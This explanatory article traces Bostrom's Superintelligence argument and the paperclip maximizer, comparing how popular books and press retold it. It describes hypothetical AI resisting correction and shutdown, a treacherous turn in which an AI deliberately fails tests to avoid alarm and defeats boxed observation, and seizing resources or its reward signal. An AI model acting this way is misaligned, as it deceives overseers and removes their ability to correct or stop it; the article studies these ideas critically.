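# How popular AI books summarized Bostrom's Superintelligence and the paperclip maximizer

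## The 2014 book and the popular books that summarized it

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a philosophy book about what could happen if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was then a professor at Oxford and the founding director of its Future of Humanity Institute, which researched large questions about the human future. He also had a background in physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic. He had previously written about existential risk (threats that could end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects) and the simulation argument, which concerns the possibility that we live in a computer simulation.

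Oxford University Press released Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. It reached number 17 on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August 2014, despite its equations and more than forty pages of endnotes. That same month, Elon Musk publicly endorsed its warning and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates said in March 2015 that he would "highly recommend" the book. Its Amazon page also carried endorsements from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Martin Rees, a past president of the Royal Society.

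Reviewers disagreed about how hard *Superintelligence* is to read. Bostrom wrote in the preface that he had tried to make it easy, but "I don't think I have quite succeeded." Tom Chivers, in the *Daily Telegraph*, found it difficult but rewarding, and the science editor of the *Financial Times* complained of opaque language. Wilson (2017), in *Book Reviews* for the journal *Information Research*, said it could not be called popular science. However, Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, judged it clearer and more rigorous than any earlier work on the subject, and Andy Fitch praised Bostrom's "lucid prose" in their interview, *Letter from Utopia*. An early Amazon customer thought a layman could follow it.

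The two camps aren't experts and laymen, since Wilson was a professor who had been around computers since the late 1950s. The reviewers probably disagreed partly because they compared the book with different things. Brundage compared it with conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books on AI risk, and Wilson compared it with popular science. Bostrom told Fitch that he had no real target audience beyond an earlier version of himself. He wanted to draw attention to the risk, break it into problems that researchers could work on, and give a more realistic picture of the human future to anyone who wanted one.

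Wilson ended by suggesting that the casual reader might do better with a few reviews that summarize the argument. Many people who know the argument presumably learned it from someone else's summary, so it matters what the summaries contain.

### The argument in six steps

The book is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is good only at chess. Bostrom makes his case for worrying about superintelligence in chapters 2 to 9.

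1. There are several possible paths to superintelligence. Researchers might write an artificial intelligence from scratch, or scan a human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer (whole brain emulation). They might also enhance biological brains, connect brains to computers, or improve the networks and organizations through which people think together. Having several paths raises the chance that at least one of them gets there. Bostrom considers the machine routes the most powerful, because people can copy, edit and enlarge software in ways that they cannot copy, edit or enlarge a brain.

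2. Once a machine reaches roughly human ability, an intelligence explosion may follow: a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by machines improving themselves or their successors. Imagine a program that becomes a better programmer than its makers and rewrites itself, after which the new version makes a better job of the next rewrite. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, in a passage that Bostrom quotes in his first chapter.

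3. If the explosion is fast, the project that gets there first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. For example, a laboratory whose system goes from human level to superintelligence in a week, while its nearest rival is six months behind, would face no opponent of comparable strength. Bostrom looked at past technology races and found that gaps of a few months to a few years were typical. A takeoff lasting days would fit inside such a gap; one lasting decades would leave room for several competitors.

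4. A superintelligence need not want what people want. A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, as a person may want to be happy without wanting happiness for the sake of anything else. The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Brundage illustrates it with someone as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and not wisdom or good judgment about what is worth doing.

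5. Whatever it wants, it will probably want certain other things as well. An instrumental goal is what an agent pursues because it helps to reach a final goal, in the way most people want money. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to share instrumental goals such as survival and resources. A machine built to calculate the digits of pi and a machine built to cure malaria could both use more computers, and neither would finish its work if somebody switched it off. Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and acquiring better technology.

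6. Controlling such a machine is difficult, and there may be only one chance to get it right. Bostrom calls this the control problem: how can the people who start a project make sure that the superintelligence it produces will act in their interest? A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop anyone from correcting it, just as the pi machine would have a reason to stop anyone from giving it a different job.

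Bostrom combines these points in about two pages. The first superintelligence might be able to decide the future alone. Nothing guarantees that it would care about people, and it could use the matter and energy they depend on to pursue whatever it did care about. Human extinction could follow without any malice. He presents this as the outline of an argument that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome", and he admits that it has loose ends. "Default" here refers to what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, and much of the rest of the book is about what that effort could be.

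The second step has some mathematics behind it. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers supply the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so each gain in ability increases the effort available for the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's ability grows exponentially.

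If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, the system's ability grows faster than exponentially. In one example, outside effort doubles that ability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times more capable. Bostrom offers these numbers as an illustration. He concedes that nobody knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve, and he does not rule out a slow takeoff.

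Informed critics also pressed hardest on this point, and Brundage reports three of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, with no one place to improve it, so a single project could hardly outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book chapter by chapter, found surprisingly little evidence that more effort, as measured by funding, reliably speeds up a technology. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might run into a wall of growing complexity, perhaps the same one that limits human minds. These objections concern how fast a machine could improve or how far ahead one project could get, not the claims about goals in the fourth and fifth steps, which Brundage called "often misunderstood". Brundage did not think that Bostrom had settled the question of speed either. He thought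 an intelligence explosion was possible enough to deserve research now, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will happen.

Bostrom also names ways that control can fail. Perverse instantiation means satisfying a stated goal in a way that the people who set it did not intend and would reject. For example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. Infrastructure profusion means turning most available resources into equipment that serves a goal, at humanity's expense. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, rebuilds the solar system as a computer. The two failures are easy to confuse, but in the second example the mathematicians would get exactly the answer they asked for, and it is the building of the computer that would kill them.

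In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against its makers once it is strong enough. It might deliberately fail some of its harder tests so that nobody becomes alarmed before it is ready. This undermines the most natural safety measure, watching the AI in a closed environment and releasing it if it behaves well, because a hostile AI would behave as well there as a friendly one.

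### How little of the book is about paperclips

The paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, is the part of *Superintelligence* that most people have heard of. Bostrom gives it very little space in the 260 pages of main text. The chapter on paths to superintelligence takes up 30 pages, with long discussions of brain scanning and of selecting embryos for intelligence.

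Another 32 pages cover control methods and the kinds of system one might build, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions. Some of these methods limit what a machine can do. Its makers could shut it in a box without outside connections, run it on slow hardware, or fit it with tripwires, such as a fake internet port that shuts the machine down if it tries to connect. Other methods are meant to shape the machine's goals.

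Values get even more space, 43 pages in two chapters. One is about how to load values into a machine. The other is about which values to choose, given that the present generation may well be wrong about ethics. It discusses in detail the idea of telling the machine to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

The index of *Superintelligence* (2014), however, lists 12 pages under "paperclip AI" and omits one other page with a passing mention. Even counted in full, these 13 pages make up 5 percent of the main text, and several of them mention paperclips only in a clause. The book's blurb lists oracles, genies, tripwires, mind crime and Malthusian economics among many other topics, but not paperclips.

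Early reviewers did not need the paperclips either. Ronald Bailey's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a short and favourable review in the libertarian magazine Reason, covered the paths to superintelligence, the control methods and the choice of values. His example of a goal gone wrong was a machine that is told to maximize human pleasure and fills vats with drugged brain circuits. Brundage used the grass counter as his example. A short summary therefore does not need the paperclips, and a writer who uses them has chosen one example from many.

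### The popular books, and three labels for what they did

Between 2015 and 2026 this argument passed into many books for general readers, which fall roughly into four kinds:

- guides by scientists, who explain how AI works and what it can and cannot do (Russell and Tegmark each went on to write one);
- histories by journalists, who follow the people and companies behind the technology;
- books for business readers, whose authors want to help a manager decide what to do about AI;
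- polemics, whose authors argue either that AI threatens everyone or that talk of such a threat is hype.

A writer's purpose affects how much of Bostrom's argument a book includes. A writer explaining machine learning has a reason to lay out the premises, while one telling the story of a company may need only a sentence on what its founders had been reading.

As early as 2015, Brundage complained that the media often mischaracterized Bostrom's ideas. Columnists were answering Musk and Gates by pointing out how limited existing AI was. Bostrom could agree with them, since he argued that making superintelligent machines safe may be hard enough to justify starting decades early. He seems to have expected misreadings, because in the preface he asks readers not to confuse each new idea with "the most similar-sounding cliché available in their cultural larders".

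Three labels help to sort the summaries. They are this reference's own, and neither Bostrom nor the popular authors use them.

A summary counts as a *serious argument* if it states the premises well enough that someone who had read only that passage could explain why a machine with no ill will toward people might still destroy them. It must include at least two premises: that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and that most goals give a machine some reason to gather resources and protect itself. It does not have to agree with the argument. Brundage's review raises objections and still easily qualifies.

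A *caricature* attributes to Bostrom a claim that his text does not contain or that he denies there, whether the writer means to mock him or praise him. The columnists who argued against an imminent AI takeover were refuting a caricature. Wilson mentions another from popular journalism about the book, a future in which intelligent robots have taken over the world.

A *punchline* uses the paperclip example for effect and leaves out the argument. A reader can test for one by removing the paperclips and checking whether any reasoning remains. None remains if a writer ends a chapter by joking that we may all become office supplies but never explains why a machine would do this. Unlike a caricature, a punchline need not contain any error, so it is harder to criticize.

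Each label applies to a passage, so one book can have two. The labels measure how faithfully a writer reports Bostrom, not whether the writer believes AI is dangerous. A sceptic's passage counts as a serious argument if it states his premises correctly before rejecting them. Telling readers that Bostrom proved we are doomed counts as a caricature, even when the writer admires him.

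## What Bostrom wrote and said about paperclips

Bostrom had been using the paperclip maximizer for eleven years when *Superintelligence* came out, and he kept changing it. In one version nobody asks for paperclips, and in another the machine runs a factory. Its goal is usually to make as many paperclips as possible, but in one version it is to make only 32. These differences matter for judging the popular books, because a writer who reported one version accurately may seem wrong when compared with another.

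### Two sentences in 2003

In a short conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom discussed the paperclip example in two sentences, a few pages apart. He warned readers that he had room only for "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas."

The earlier sentence comes from a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, one of which is that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom first describes a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt. He then says that a superintelligence's sole goal could be something "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible," and that it would resist any attempt to alter that goal. Bostrom is making a point about which minds are possible, and no one dies in the example. Paperclips suit his point because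 no one expects a brilliant mind to care about them.

He explains the resistance two pages later. If your top goal is X, you have no reason to turn yourself into someone who wants Y when doing so would make X less likely. Someone who tried to become a person who wants to hurt you would not really be your friend. Bostrom meant this as reassurance, since it implies that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately give up its friendliness. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximizer will not deliberately give up its goal of making paperclips. He adds that the argument applies only to a mind with a clearly identified top goal, which people may not have because they have competing drives.

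Bostrom describes the destruction near the end of the paper, where he discusses whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. He writes that its builders might make it serve only a small group of people. Or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goals and build a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, which then transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities."

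Retellings often leave out two details of that sentence. The Earth turns into factories, not paperclips, and nobody wanted paperclips, since the goal came from a mistake. Bostrom doesn't say what the programmers were trying to build or where they went wrong.

The paragraph does allow another reading, though. It goes on to describe a "false utopia", a future that looks desirable now but has lost something essential to human flourishing. It ends with a warning to be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it. The warning fits the false utopia better than the paperclips, which nobody wished for, but a quick reader will apply it to both. Bostrom does not seem to have worried much about badly worded requests in 2003. Earlier in the paper, he suggests that people could ask the superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, which would reduce the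 risk from clumsy wording.

Bostrom first published the paperclip example in a paper that favoured building superintelligence. He thought the safest course was probably to build it, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could protect people from other dangers such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology.

### The factory in the 2014 book

Bostrom used paperclips again in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which set out the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence in a form that he largely reused in *Superintelligence*. Making paperclips is one of three silly goals in the paper, along with counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever. Bostrom claims that it would be easier to build an AI with a goal like these than one with human values. If so, a careless project is more likely to end up with a simple goal,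 and the example is about which AIs people are likely to build as well as which minds are possible.

Chapter 8 of the 2014 book mentions paperclips in a parenthesis during the main argument, almost unchanged from the 2012 paper. In the famous version a few pages later, an AI that manages a factory's production has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth and then more and more of the observable universe into paperclips.

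This version differs from the 2003 one in ways that shaped what came later. The machine now has a job in a paperclip factory, where its goal is reasonable, so readers can easily picture the manager who set it. The universe also ends up as paperclips, whereas in 2003 it was being turned into factories. The new version is easier to remember, but also easier to mistake for a story about a careless order, which the 2003 version was not.

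Bostrom put the paperclip factory in a section on what he calls malignant failures, which would cause an existential catastrophe and so leave no chance to try again. He points out that a project must succeed at a great deal before it can fail this way, because one that gets most things wrong produces a machine too weak to do much harm.

### Why the paperclips are not under "Make us smile"

Bostrom discusses perverse instantiation and infrastructure profusion under separate headings, and he puts the paperclip factory under infrastructure profusion. The "make us smile" example comes under perverse instantiation. The machine first paralyses people's faces into smiles. When the programmers tell it to make people smile without directly interfering with their facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. When they then ask it to make people happy instead, it puts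 electrodes into the pleasure centres of people's brains.

Each repair rules out one bad method and leaves others the programmers hadn't thought of. People don't notice these gaps when they talk to each other, because anyone who hears "make us smile" thinks of jokes, not nerve damage. Bostrom also tells readers who expect the machine to know what was meant that it might know perfectly well and still not care.

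A simple way to tell the two failures apart is to ask whether the people who set the goal would be pleased with the result if it came with no side effects. They would be pleased with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but not with a permanently frozen smile.

The paperclip example falls between infrastructure profusion and perverse instantiation. A factory owner would welcome the first few million paperclips, and the danger up to that point comes from whatever the machine builds to make them. But nobody wants a universe full of paperclips, so the later ones look more like perverse instantiation. Another of Bostrom's examples also fits both categories. A machine whose goal is to maximize its reward signal takes control of the signal and sets it as high as it will go, which is perverse instantiation. It then gathers all the resources it can for the sake of that signal, which is infrastructure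 profusion.

Careful readers have understandably merged perverse instantiation and infrastructure profusion. The philosopher John Danaher called infrastructure profusion a specific form of perverse instantiation in a 2014 commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). A participant in an online reading group on the book also combined the two in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, the group's December 2014 post on this part of chapter 8.

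The two problems are still worth separating because they need different fixes. Better wording could in principle fix the smile problem, if somebody found words that captured what people want. In the next part of the chapter, Bostrom describes a machine that does not stop even though its goal has no obvious fault in its wording.

### A machine that wants exactly one million paperclips

Bostrom argues that a machine asked for a million paperclips might not switch itself off after making them. Asking for a fixed number is the obvious reply to the factory story, in which the machine is asked for as many as possible.

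Bostrom first raised the problem in a footnote to the 2012 paper. The footnote describes an agent whose goal is "to make 32 paperclips." Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification. Each test is worth much less than the one before, but he expects the agent to go on testing as long as it has nothing better to do.

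*Superintelligence* (2014) raises the number to a million and explains the reasoning more fully. A sensible machine can never put the probability that it has failed at exactly zero, because it might have miscounted or have false memories. If the goal is at least a million, it keeps making paperclips in case some of the earlier ones do not qualify. If the goal is exactly a million, extra paperclips would mean failure, so it counts and inspects the ones it has.

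Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the machine gets a score of 1 if it has reached its goal and 0 if it has not. It has made its paperclips, counted them, and is 99.9999 percent sure that it has succeeded. It is an expected-utility maximizer, which means that it works out the average score for each available action, weighting every outcome by its probability, and picks the action with the highest average. If it stops now:

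0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × 0 = 0.999999

Now suppose that one more recount would find and correct half of the mistakes that might remain. If it recounts:

0.9999995 × 1 + 0.0000005 × 0 = 0.9999995

The gain is only one part in two million, and a person would stop there. But the machine only compares the two totals, so if recounting has no downside, it recounts because the second total is larger. It then faces the same choice with half as much to gain, and it recounts again, because the chance of failure halves each time but never reaches zero.

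The checking becomes dangerous because recounting soon stops being useful. Another count will not reveal that the machine's memory is faulty or that it hallucinated the whole batch. To rule out such errors, the machine needs better instruments and more computing power. Danaher describes how Bostrom imagines it building an enormous computer to make sure it has not overlooked some obscure way it could have failed. People who need the same materials and energy then become obstacles, even though the goal was tiny.

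The example depends on recounting not lowering the machine's score, a condition Bostrom included in his footnote, where the agent goes on only if it faces "no relevant cost". Suppose each recount instead takes one hundred-millionth of a point from the machine. The first recount gains it fifty times that much, so it goes ahead. The sixth gains about 1.6 hundred-millionths, which is just enough to be worth doing, but the seventh gains only about 0.8, so the machine stops after six. If each recount takes a millionth of a point, the machine never starts.

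So a penalty on effort works, at least in theory, but it is difficult to penalize the right thing. A penalty for each recount, or for electricity use, gives the machine no reason to avoid other damage. It could choose a method that uses little electricity and ruins a river. The designers would also have to set the size of the penalty before they knew what methods the machine would invent. And the penalty has to be part of the machine's final goal, because otherwise it is just another obstacle to get around.

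Having other goals would have some of the same effect. A person who has counted the paperclips twice has other things to do, such as eating lunch, and a third count would delay them. A deadline also helps. If the goal is to make a million paperclips by midnight, nothing the machine does after midnight can change the result, although it still has reason to acquire whatever is useful before then. *Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons among the possible ways to avoid the problem, along with goals that are easy to fulfil and an aversion to risk.

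Bostrom considers satisficing, which means settling for a good enough result instead of looking for the best one. He discusses two ways of building this into a machine and thinks neither is safe.

The designers could set the goal to accept any number of paperclips within a range, such as Danaher's example of 800,000 to 1.5 million. This makes success more likely, since a small miscount no longer matters. But the machine still can't be certain that its total is within the range, so it would gain something by checking, and the argument still holds.

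The designers could instead change how the machine makes decisions, telling it to accept any plan with at least, say, a 95 percent chance of success. In the worked example this stops the recounting, because a machine that is 99.9999 percent sure it has made a million paperclips is already past the threshold. Bostrom objects that nothing guarantees the machine will start with the plan a person would choose, which is to build one modest factory. Turning the whole planet into factories also gives it at least a 95 percent chance of making a million paperclips, so the rule allows that plan too. The designers would need another reason to expect the machine to come up with the sensible plan first.

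Danaher was not sure what to make of this. He noticed that Bostrom answers every proposed fix with another remote possibility, and that nobody knows how remote a possibility has to be before we can safely ignore it when the machine is far cleverer than we are. It is a fair complaint. The worked example shows only that a certain kind of agent would keep going, not that anyone would build one.

Some members of the reading group doubted that anyone would build a paperclip maximizer. One wrote that people settle for good enough, pursue many goals and take into account the effort of gathering information, and that any sensibly designed mind would do the same. The comment ended with "DROP THE PAPERCLIP MAXIMIZERS ALREADY." Another member replied that human minds are messy because evolution made them, and that someone who writes a mind from scratch could give it a single goal.

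A third suggestion was to ask for ten paperclips and then nothing more, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. Its proponent argued that a machine able to understand "make ten paperclips" could understand the rest as well. The weak point of this argument is that "disturbing the world" is hard to define, unlike a paperclip. Making even ten paperclips disturbs the world a little, so somebody has to decide how much is too much. Bostrom's passage on fixed numbers is best read as an answer to people who think a small goal is automatically safe, not as proof that safe goals are impossible.

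### Who thought of it first

Bostrom may not have invented the paperclip maximizer. The other candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher who helped start the field of AI safety and whom Bostrom thanks in the book's acknowledgements. The earliest confirmed public mention is a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed future technology. He casually mentioned a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips," without introducing it as a new idea.

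Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003. Yudkowsky had used the paperclip example more than four months earlier, but authors write conference papers well before they present them, so Bostrom could have written his paragraph first. His paper cites Yudkowsky twice on other matters and credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky said on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier post that he remembered writing.

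In their encyclopedia entry on the paperclip maximizer, writers at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, credited the idea first to Bostrom's 2003 paper, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and finally to Yudkowsky's post to the mailing list.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been arguing about the underlying question for years. In an exchange from December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) expected superintelligent beings to be bound by whatever was objectively moral. Bostrom replied that he was not at all certain of this, since very intelligent people can also be very wicked. Bostrom was the first of the two to make the point that the paperclips would later illustrate.

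The idea of a harmless-looking task that consumes the solar system is older than the paperclip example. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces Bostrom's other example, in which an AI rebuilds the solar system as a computer to work on a proof, to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT. It also points to a longer discussion in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which Bostrom cites in his 2003 paper. If the attribution to Minsky is right, neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was the first to describe such a task. The paperclip example made the goal pointless. A mathematician wants the proof, and a proof can be finished, but a paperclip maximizer never finishes and nobody benefits from its work.

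An early exchange on SL4, another mailing list about future technology, shows why the pointlessness matters. One correspondent thought that such a machine might consider what paperclips are for, switch to plastic, move on to report covers and eventually abandon paper. The reply, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, was that none of this matters to "a mind that only wants paperclips". The correspondent was treating paperclips as a way to keep documents tidy, but they are the imaginary machine's final goal.

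Yudkowsky has also come to dispute what the example means. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* explains that many people took it to be about an AI specifically instructed to make paperclips, which would make it a failure of what researchers now call outer alignment, where people give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he meant a failure of inner alignment, where people aim for one goal and the machine ends up with another, much as a school that tries to teach curiosity may produce pupils who care only about marks. In his version, no one chose the machine's goal, and the way to satisfy it that takes the fewest resources happens to be making tiny molecular shapes that resemble paperclips. The new name, "squiggle", is meant to stop readers from thinking of ordinary paperclips.

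Yudkowsky may well remember his intention correctly, but his March 2003 post does not prove it. The post mentions paperclips and manufacturing, but not molecules or a factory order. The entry's editors first stated the inner-alignment lesson as fact and later rewrote it as something that Yudkowsky "has since stated", which suggests they had become more cautious.

Bostrom's 2003 paper fits either account, since a mistake in designing a goal system could mean choosing the wrong goal or failing to implement the right one. The 2014 book is much harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's account, because its machine has a production job and a goal to match. Readers who think that somebody ordered the paperclips could have found that idea in Bostrom.

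Researchers also use the phrase more loosely. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on a now-defunct site that explained AI safety, first defines the term strictly, as a machine whose score depends on how many paperclips exist and how long each one lasts. According to a note at the end, someone who predicts that an AI will "become a paperclip maximizer" may only mean that its goal will miss what people want and that the result will be just as worthless. A journalist who hears the phrase from a researcher could easily take it literally.

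### What reporters made of it

The press versions from around the time of the book are much shorter than Bostrom's and add their own details. The *Chronicle of Higher Education*, a newspaper for American universities, ran one in 2014, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk posted part of it as *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*. In this version, someone programs a machine to get as many paperclips as possible. The machine collects them, realizes that it could get more if it were smarter, and improves itself. It then buys paperclips, steals them and perhaps turns the Earth into a factory. The reporter blames "bad programming".

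Bostrom's machine does not collect, buy or steal paperclips in any of the passages described above. An older version of the Alignment Forum's entry does include an AI that collects paperclips and earns money to buy them before it improves its own intelligence. The reporter may have got the sequence from there, or from someone who had read it. The reporter's account is still a decent summary because it explains why a machine with a dull goal would try to become more intelligent, which many shorter versions leave out.

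Just before the story, the reporter writes that Bostrom thinks the danger comes from a powerful, nonhuman agent that "lacks common sense". This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it does not fit the book well. On the book's third page, Bostrom describes machines that match humans in general intelligence as "possessing common sense" along with the ability to learn, reason and plan. A superintelligence is supposed to be far beyond that level.

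In Chapter 8, Bostrom imagines a future in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians by mistake, and some people respond by calling for smarter systems with more common sense. They get these systems, and accidents become rarer. Everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer, and that conclusion leads them into disaster despite the systems' greater common sense.

The paraphrase has some basis. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that artificial minds might make kinds of mistake that even the most hapless human would avoid. "Common sense" can also mean having ordinary human priorities, and the reporter may have meant that. A person who spends their life savings on garden gnomes may understand money perfectly well, but their friends will still say they have no common sense. However, a reader who has seen only the newspaper version will probably picture a machine too stupid to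 realize that people do not want to be paperclips, whereas Bostrom's machine could know this and turn them into paperclips anyway.

Bostrom's spoken version was closer to his 2003 paper. The NZ Herald reported a talk in Santa Fe, New Mexico, in which he described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and "this bubble of paper clips spreading through the universe." The part the newspaper quoted mentions no factory or careless programmer. The bubble matches a serious passage in chapter 7 of his book, where a superintelligence sends out self-copying probes and its equipment spreads from the home planet in a rough sphere, at some fraction of the speed of light. Few people in the audience can have recognized the passage, and the bubble seems merely funny without that background.

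The reporter also writes that the machine decides to turn everything on Earth, including the human race, into paperclips. That is a fair inference, since Bostrom lists the conveniently located atoms in human bodies among the reasons people might not survive. But he also points out that people depend on many other resources, so the machine could kill them by taking their farmland, without turning them into paperclips.

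People who had read the book remembered the factory. The newsletter Microcosmographia's *Every Paragraph A Doomsday* (2015) called *Superintelligence* "surreally hilarious" for taking absurd scenarios so seriously, and gave the example of an AI set up at a factory that converts the whole observable universe to paperclips. A decade later, writers had started to mix the different versions. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a 2025 book chapter about Bostrom, has him imagine a machine assigned to improve a paperclip factory's output, but completes the story with a quotation from his 2003 paper, in which nobody had asked the machine for paperclips.

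## Summaries that make it a story about badly worded instructions

Bostrom classed the paperclip factory as infrastructure profusion, where the problem is how much a machine will use up in pursuit of its goal. Most popular retellings instead place the problem in the instruction. A person carelessly asks for paperclips, the machine takes the request literally, and everyone dies as a result. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with people who work on AI, Ford told Bostrom he always heard the problem described as giving a system a goal that it then pursues in a way we dislike.

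*AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways*, a news article in The Decoder about one of Bostrom's later books, describes a machine that has the task of producing as many paperclips as possible and "interprets its task literally, without ethical values." The phrase "without ethical values" is fair to Bostrom, but the literal interpretation isn't in his factory passage. The machine there has no sentence to interpret, because making as many paperclips as possible is already its final goal. Strictly speaking, the article's summary is a very mild caricature.

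*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, first tells the usual story in full. John asks an AI called Mary to get him as many paperclips as she can. She empties his bank account, trades Bitcoin, opens factories and releases a bioweapon so that nobody can turn her off. The post then objects that Mary sounds like an evil genie, who might have done what John wanted if he had been more precise.

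One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12* had already distinguished two kinds of perversity. Genies in stories try to trick people to teach them a lesson about rash wishes, while the other kind of agent does exactly what its goal requires and harms people as a side effect. Bostrom's machine is the second kind, but a reader who knows the story as a wish gone wrong will probably imagine a machine that is trying to trick people.

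### King Midas

Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) presents Bostrom's paperclips as the moral of King Midas applied to AI. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. Heylighen takes the name "King Midas problem" from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). In Heylighen's version of the paperclip story, we program a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible, and it discovers ways to convert sand, water, air and people into paperclips. We are too slow to grasp its strategy and not intelligent enough to reason with it, and we are turned into paperclips as Midas's loved ones were turned into gold.

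The story of Midas illustrates why goals are hard to write down. Suppose his palace contains 100 things, including ten meals, and a machine scores one point for each thing it turns to gold. Turning everything to gold scores 100, while sparing the meals scores only 90, so Midas starves. The formula gives no points for keeping food edible, and a machine that maximizes its score will give up anything the formula leaves out for even a small gain.

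Now suppose Midas adds five points for every meal that stays edible:

sparing only the meals: 90 + (10 × 5) = 140

sparing the meals and the family: 86 + (10 × 5) = 136

Midas can eat again, but the formula still scores his family four points higher as statues. He could add them to the formula too, but he would then discover other things he had left out. Danaher's commentary for the IEET quotes a comparison by Yudkowsky that makes the same point. Dialing nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly does not connect you to someone who is 90 percent similar to the person you wanted.

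In Bostrom's argument, people die largely because they depend on resources that the machine can use. Midas's gift needs no raw materials, so it doesn't compete with him for land, metal or electricity. The myth therefore cannot explain why a machine built to prove a theorem might be as dangerous as one that makes gold.

Wish stories also tend to let people undo the damage. Heylighen describes three-wish stories in which the second wish makes things worse and the last puts everything back. In Ovid's version of the Midas story, the god who granted the wish shows Midas how to wash it off. The failures Bostrom calls malignant leave no chance to try again, and the machine he describes would resist anyone who tried to give it a better goal.

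### Chivers's paperclips and Mickey Mouse's broom

Tom Chivers, who had reviewed *Superintelligence* for the *Daily Telegraph*, later wrote *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), a popular book about the people who worry most about AI. A blogger quoted its paperclip passage at length in a 2020 piece titled *Star Trek*. In the passage, a human-level AI receives "an apparently harmless instruction" to make paperclips. Instead of a small press, it builds a larger factory that can make thousands a minute. Then it uses some of its resources for processors and memory so that it can think better about paperclips. In the end, every atom in the solar system is part of a paperclip, a paperclip-making machine, a computer that plans the work, or a space probe heading for Proxima Centauri to "set up a franchise there."

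The opening of Chivers's summary makes the paperclip maximizer sound like a story about wording. Nobody tells the AI how many paperclips to make, and Chivers assumes it will try to make as many as it can. Bostrom avoids this gap by making the largest possible number the AI's goal from the start.

The rest of the passage is about resources. It illustrates infrastructure profusion better than Bostrom did because Chivers lists the infrastructure itself, such as factories, computers and probes, while Bostrom's famous sentence describes the universe being turned into paperclips.

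The passage doesn't name Bostrom or explain what happens to people, although they could hardly survive in a solar system with no atoms to spare. The two chapters after "Paperclips and Mickey Mouse" supply the missing premises and make the paperclip story part of a serious argument. They are called "You can be intelligent, and still want to do stupid things" and "If you want to achieve your goals, not dying is a good start". The first title is the orthogonality thesis in plain English, and the second is part of instrumental convergence.

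Mickey Mouse is there because he plays the sorcerer's apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia*. He enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. This comparison is closer to Bostrom than Midas is, because the broom carries out a task, and the task is limited to filling one cauldron.

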